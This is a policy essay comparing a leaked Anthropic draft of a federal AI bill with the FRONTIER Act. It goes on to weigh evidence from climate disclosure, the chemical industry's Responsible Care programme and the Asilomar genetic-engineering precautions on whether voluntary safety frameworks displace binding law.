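On 16 October Politico published Anthropic's confidential bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already there, and a comparison with the FRONTIER Act shows why.

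| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Need a federal licence | Need no licence |
| Blocking a model | The secretary acts first, and courts review later | The government must first persuade a court |
| What the government must show | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| State laws | Overrides duties in three areas | Overrides some laws |

Both proposals use the same test for blocking a model, but in practice they differ on whether the model stays on the market during a dispute. The FRONTIER Act keeps it off, which costs the company weeks of sales if the government is wrong. Anthropic's draft lets it stay on, so a dangerous model remains in use for weeks if the government is right. Anthropic had just lost two models for 19 days, which gave it an obvious interest in its own approach, but also some direct experience of why a company might want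 a judge involved.

The draft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's public position. Transformer noted in June that Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases. A power that depends on proving imminent catastrophe in court would be of little use against the uncertain kind of danger Anthropic found in its own biology tests. Anthropic told critics that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The next month, Amodei publicly opposed a broad federal override of stricter state laws.

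A leaked draft is also a negotiating document, and Anthropic may have been seeking wording that Republicans would accept. Even so, the two sets of drafters shared nearly all their terms but disagreed about who should have to prove what before a model comes off the market.

### What divides people who share the terms

Members of both parties oppose preemption, which would override state laws. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and many Democrats do not want to lose state protections. Preemption was a main reason the White House wanted a federal law.

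As a compromise, the FRONTIER Act would override state rules in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. States would keep their laws that protect children, their general consumer and civil rights laws, and their rules for their own use of AI. State attorneys general could also enforce the federal duties. But the override has no end date, whereas the one in the June draft would have lasted three years.

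The bill would also end state requirements before much of what replaces them took effect. If it became law on 1 March 2027, states would immediately lose the power to enforce their framework requirements, but companies could wait until 1 March 2028 to publish a federal framework. They would have to hire a verifier later still, a year after the government had licensed one with room for new clients. For up to a year, a developer could therefore be free of the duty to publish a framework, which it already meets in California.

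The bill's three listed areas, which are transparency, audits and incident reports, do not obviously cover a state law that bans the release of dangerous models. The bill might therefore override the modest duties that states enacted while leaving room for the strong ones that their governors refused. Developers would contest this reading, because another clause protects state rules on the use of AI only if they place no duties on developers concerning a model's training or release. The bill's supporters could settle the question with one sentence, but they might lose votes whichever way they wrote it.

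The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) included whistleblower protections, but the compromise FRONTIER Act has none. California's protections would probably survive because they fall outside the three areas.

The bill protects verifiers from liability but does not settle when a developer must pay for harm that its model causes. Trahan plans separate legislation to make clear that companies can be responsible when their systems act harmfully. That would give companies a financial reason to reduce risks without requiring anyone to measure those risks beforehand, which is useful when tests are ambiguous. It would work less well for the worst cases, because a disaster could cost far more than a company owns.

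"Licensing" covers several proposals. The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers and register developers, but a developer that had filed its forms could release a model without permission. The June interventions came closer to requiring permission for each model. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration able to delay a company's revenue could demand favours, such as limits on what a model may express. This danger is greatest when the standard is secret, as it is now. A published standard with deadlines and appeals would reduce the danger, but people who distrust the officials in charge could still reasonably object.

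### Congress after the November elections

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The House did pass a bill that week to make data centres pay for the new electricity supply they need. Saxena also describes a measure requiring transparency, incident reporting and outside audits, which sounds like the FRONTIER Act. However, as of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed only the bill's introduction and its referral to two committees, both on 23 July.

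The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the act's sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it under Democratic leaders.

Those leaders have promised more AI legislation. Claims Journal reports that Trahan wants independent experts, similar to the verifiers in her bill with Obernolte, to evaluate leading models against safety standards. Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, promised "responsible regulations" that also encourage innovation. Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency with power over AI companies. Chuck Schumer, the expected Senate majority leader, named household energy costs as a priority. By 4 December, Democrats were arguing that AI's rapid growth required action, according to Associated Press'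 *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026).

Trump has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Democrats could instead attach AI provisions to a bill Congress has to pass every year. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks the chance of legislation is "much higher than people anticipate", partly because a crisis could create enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

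In a Reuters poll published in October, most voters thought that the administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and wanted new rules. They may not agree on which rules, because a voter worried about electricity bills and one worried about biological weapons can give the same answer.

Control of the committees will let Democrats compel testimony without passing a law, and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI executives to appear under oath. A committee could ask what a company's tests had found, which thresholds its models had crossed and what its staff had recommended. The designers of safety frameworks expected companies to bring such findings to lawmakers voluntarily, but lawmakers may be able to demand them in 2027.

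## Other industries: climate disclosure, chemicals and genetic engineering

Older industries offer evidence for and against critics' 2023 warning that voluntary measures would displace binding law. A voluntary standard for reporting climate risks became law in several countries. Chemical companies set up their own safety programme after a disaster, and its members did no better than other companies. Biologists wrote precautions for genetic engineering, and Congress then failed to pass a law on it.

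### Climate disclosure

In 2015 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures. Its members came mostly from banks, insurers, investors and large companies. In June 2017 they recommended that companies publish eleven items about climate change, including how the board oversees climate risk, how that risk could affect the business, how managers deal with it, and which targets and measurements the company uses.

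A company could follow these recommendations without agreeing that climate change threatened its profits, much as a sceptical AI developer can publish a safety framework. Thousands of organisations declared their support for the recommendations, but fewer followed them. In its last review, the task force found that 58 percent of the large public companies it examined had published at least five of the eleven recommended items for 2022, and only 4 percent had published all eleven.

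By then some governments had stopped relying on voluntary disclosure. New Zealand passed a reporting law in 2021. Britain first required its most prominent listed companies to report or explain why they had not, and in April 2022 it legally required more than 1,300 large companies to report. Campos had asked for an example of a field that began with weak commitments and substantially raised them within five years. Climate disclosure went from a recommendation to British law in less than five years, but the law required much the same information as the recommendation.

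The United States had the same voluntary standard but a different result. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024, paused it a month later when opponents sued, and stopped defending it in court after Trump returned to office. The government's preferences mattered more than the companies' promises, as they did with the White House pledges on AI.

The British law requires companies to report on climate change, not to cut emissions. Britain's emissions have fallen, but much more because of a carbon price and the closure of coal power stations than because of reporting. Britain had also set national emissions targets in law in 2008, before it required this reporting. Worldwide, energy-related emissions reached a record in 2024.

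Disclosure can still change what companies do. An older British rule from 2013 made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions. Economists compared these companies with similar European ones and estimated that the rule cut emissions by about 8 percent. It required a figure that anyone could compare across companies and years. AI companies' safety frameworks contain no such figure, and SB 53 does not require one.

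### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It hurt Americans' opinion of the whole chemical industry, which 30 percent viewed favourably in 1980 and only 14 percent in 1990. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish between companies. Nash studied the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they appear in industries that the public and government consider unsafe or untrustworthy.

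The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched its Responsible Care program in the United States in October 1989. Members had to accept ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Members graded themselves each year, and no outsider had to check the grades. By 2000 the association had not expelled any company for noncompliance.

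*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the Responsible Care programme had reduced pollution. It used data for 1987 to 1996 from the toxic release reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

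Some chemicals are far more poisonous than others, so King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by how small a spill legally had to be reported, with lower thresholds counting for more. Arsenic spills had to be reported from one pound, and a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. A company's score was the average of its facilities' scores, with larger facilities counting for more.

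Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because too few companies joined or left during the period for the test to detect much. The researchers were cautious about claiming that membership did harm, but more confident that it had not sped up improvement.

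The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990 non-members improved faster, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing critics' attention to non-members. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

The study measured pollution, so it cannot show whether Responsible Care prevented any laws. The timing suggests that the programme did not prevent the most important ones. In 1986, three years before the programme began in the United States, Congress responded to Bhopal by requiring the reports that King and Lenox later used. In 1990, a year after the programme began there, Congress ordered new rules to prevent chemical accidents.

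Chemical plant security after the attacks of September 2001 is a more likely case of a voluntary programme displacing regulation. A Senate committee approved a chemical plant security bill in July 2002, but the industry opposed it and it never became law. That October, The Duke Chronicle (2002) quoted an industry representative who responded to King and Lenox's findings by citing the industry's new mandatory security programme, which included third-party verification. Congress did not authorise general federal security standards for chemical plants until 2006. The industry's programme may have contributed to the delay, but ordinary lobbying could explain it just as well.

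Self-regulation has worked better in nuclear power. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who concluded that the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish those that ignored it. The institute twice passed its assessment of a member to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* similarly finds that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of law, and often on outside checks. So a voluntary programme may need the threat of regulation to work, even if companies adopted it to remove that threat.

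### Asilomar and the bills of 1977 and 1978

In July 1974, eleven prominent biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Nobody had been hurt, but the biologists worried that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. About 140 scientists met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated danger, and that the riskiest experiments should wait.

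The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment and banned a few kinds of experiments. These levels are closely related to the biosafety levels on which Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels.

The guidelines applied to research that the NIH funded, and a laboratory that ignored them could lose its grant, but private companies were free to ignore them. This was the kind of gap that Hubinger later expected lawmakers to close. Members of Congress proposed to extend the precautions to everyone. In 1977 Senator Edward Kennedy backed a national commission with power over the research, and a House committee considered a milder bill, but both proposals stalled. A revised House bill cleared a committee in 1978 but never reached a full House vote.

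Many scientists had lobbied against the bills because they feared that rigid laws would obstruct their work. They could point to the guidelines as evidence that someone was already managing the risk. The guidelines therefore seem to have displaced legislation, but the evidence about the danger had also changed. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in most experiments could not easily be made to cause an epidemic. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill that September, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines within two years.

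Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, regulated genetic engineering research by city ordinance in 1977, and from 1978 British law required laboratories to notify the authorities of such work. Scientific self-restraint therefore did not make legislation impossible, but in Washington it provided a plausible alternative when the danger seemed to be shrinking. Since none of the feared epidemics has occurred, the lack of a federal statute may have been a reasonable outcome.

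### How voluntary action can make a law not worth fighting for

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explained why a company might act voluntarily to avoid a law. People who want a law have to inform themselves, organise and lobby, so they will campaign only if the law would improve matters by more than the campaign costs. Companies can therefore prevent the campaign by making just enough improvements themselves that the remaining gain would be less than its cost.

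Suppose, using invented figures, that a safety law is worth $100 million to the public, and that a campaign for it costs $30 million and has an even chance of success. The expected gain from campaigning is $50 million, so the campaign is worthwhile. If companies voluntarily provide protection worth $50 million, the law would add only another $50 million. The expected gain would then be $25 million, which is less than the campaign costs.

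| Situation | Expected gain from a campaign | Worth $30 million? |
|---|---|---|
| No voluntary protection | $50 million | Yes |
| All companies join and provide $50 million of protection | $25 million | **No** |
| Half of them join and provide $25 million | $37.5 million | Yes |
| All join, but the public expects only half the protection to materialise | $37.5 million | Yes |
| All join, then an accident doubles what the law is worth | $75 million | Yes |

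The companies could have stopped at just over $40 million of protection, and in the model they would.

Displacement can leave the public better off. In the example, people get $50 million of protection for certain, whereas a campaign without any voluntary protection would have left them with $20 million on average after costs. Maxwell and colleagues identified conditions under which both sides gain, because neither has to spend money on lobbying. This result depends on the companies delivering the protection. If they deliver only $10 million while the public believes it is getting $50 million, people give up a campaign that would have left them $15 million better off on average.

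Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and also found that companies reduced their toxic releases when membership grew. This supports the first half of the theory, that companies volunteer when they expect a law, but doesn't establish the second half, that volunteering prevents the law.

Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, modelled how the contest over regulation unfolds over time and found that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. A delay may be tolerable with slow, reversible pollution but very harmful with a technology that changes every few months.

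A lack of legislation after a voluntary agreement does not prove that the agreement displaced it. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argued that governments may turn to weak voluntary agreements because political opposition has already made a stronger measure impossible. The September 2026 White House accord could have displaced legislation, but Lyon's explanation fits better because Trump opposed legislation before the companies signed.

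### Experiments on displacement

Experiments can separate these explanations by telling only some participants about a voluntary programme. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) did this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* with three groups that demand environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. They recruited the activists with help from Audubon, a bird conservation society.

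Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. The result for officials is especially important because a few officials who believe a problem is under control can block a law that most voters still want. But these were survey answers, and an official facing angry constituents or a recent accident might answer differently.

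*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,564 people in Switzerland. It was run around a real referendum on whether to hold Swiss companies responsible for human rights abuses and environmental damage abroad. About 60 percent of respondents initially supported state intervention. Voluntary action by companies reduced that support, but only credible initiatives reduced it substantially.

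In November 2020 the proposal won 50.7 percent of the vote but failed because it also needed a majority of the cantons. A weaker alternative, which relied mainly on reporting duties, took effect in 2022. The experiment cannot show that voluntary initiatives decided the referendum, but the vote was so close that they could have mattered even if they reduced support only slightly.

Voluntary action might also have the opposite effect. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, set out the hypothesis that when companies change their practices, people notice a problem they had not thought needed a law. The designers of AI safety frameworks hoped for something similar. A framework could have both effects at once, persuading one legislator that AI is dangerous and another that companies are managing the danger.

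### What the public thinks about AI

Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment on AI. The closest study is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026). In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied in whether they favoured safety or innovation, government or company authority, and national or international rules.

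Participants preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, but government to company authority by only about 3. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese favoured government, Brazilians slightly favoured companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. For AI at work, participants across the seven countries had no clear preference between government and companies. Participants rated even the less popular options above the midpoint of the scale. Many people who want AI regulated might therefore accept self-regulation if it seemed to deliver safety, and self-regulation could then displace a law. But Lundgren and Tallberg did not tell participants what companies were already doing, so they could not measure whether that information lowers support for a law.

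American polls suggest that three years of safety frameworks have not satisfied the public. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 American citizens in February and March, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that nearly two-thirds thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 89 percent of adults supported mandatory disclosure of safety tests. No poll can rule out that demand for regulation would have been even higher without the frameworks.

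Verasight also asked about the regulations AI companies had proposed for their own industry. Only 9 percent of adults thought the companies had designed them mainly to protect the public, while 43 percent thought they were mainly for the companies' benefit. If people view voluntary frameworks with the same suspicion, the Swiss results imply that the frameworks do little to reduce public support for a law. Officials, who know the companies better and sometimes depend on them, may be easier to reassure. British ministers gave up their AI bill partly to protect their access to models, although they still considered AI dangerous.

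### When voluntary measures lead to law

The designers of safety frameworks wanted as many companies as possible to join, but Malhotra and colleagues found in their experiments that full participation reduced demand for law the most. An industry in which 80 percent have committed to a standard, as Hubinger describes, may be close to the best case, because enough companies would have joined to prove that the standard works while leaving enough holdouts to justify a law. Climate reporting fits this pattern, since most large companies published something but very few published everything. California's legislature likewise justified SB 53 by noting that not all AI developers reported consistently.

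A law is also easier to pass when someone powerful benefits from it. Investors wanted comparable climate reports, and companies that already reported had little to lose if competitors had to do the same. Nobody with similar influence stood to gain from a federal law on genetic engineering, and the scientists who knew most about the subject expected to lose. In AI, a company that pays for expensive safeguards has a reason to want them required of its competitors, but that reason doesn't extend to requirements beyond what it already does.

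New evidence can strengthen or weaken the case for regulation. Bhopal led to legislation before the American chemical industry had its voluntary programme in place. The Falmouth workshop on genetic engineering made a danger look smaller and weakened the case for the bills then in Congress. In AI, the 2025 biological weapons trial had an effect closer to Falmouth's, while the effect of the Hugging Face hack was somewhat like that of an industrial accident.

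Finally, a law that requires what companies already do is much easier to pass than one that requires more. Climate reporting became law because companies already knew how to do it. No voluntary programme had made deep emission cuts similarly routine, and a disclosure law did not make them cheaper. Lawmakers who want to mandate an AI safeguard may therefore get more help from one company that has used it for a year than from ten that have only described it.

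### Where the comparison with AI is weak

King and Lenox could expose the failings of Responsible Care because federal law made factories report their emissions of specific chemicals. They doubted that such a study was possible in most other industries. AI has no agreed measure of danger and no public record of releases, so a comparable failure could go unnoticed for years. This may make displacement more likely, because people cannot tell whether a convincing document reflects real protection.

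AI companies' motives are also more mixed than those in Maxwell and colleagues' model. A writer in City Journal urges AI developers to regulate themselves and quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor, who says companies do so partly "to stave off federal or state intervention". But Anthropic and Microsoft have asked for binding law, which companies in the model would never do. Their requests could still fit the model if they want a mild law to avoid a strict one. A milder law did displace a stricter one in New York, where the governor replaced a ban on dangerous releases with a near copy of California's disclosure law.

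The number of companies matters too. Responsible Care had to influence well over a hundred companies, which made it easy for a poor performer to hide. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and one company's accident can damage all of them, as in nuclear power. They could in principle watch one another closely, but in the United States, at least, they have no regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to act on what they find.

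Genetic engineering differs from AI in how research was funded and how quickly its subject changed, though it is the most appealing comparison because scientists raised the alarm before any disaster. Most of the researchers in the 1970s worked at universities and relied on a public funder that could withhold money, whereas today's frontier AI developers raise money from investors who expect a return. The biologists could also learn much of what they needed to know about one laboratory bacterium within a few years, and it stayed the same while they studied it. The models in the Active Site trial were outdated before the trial ended.
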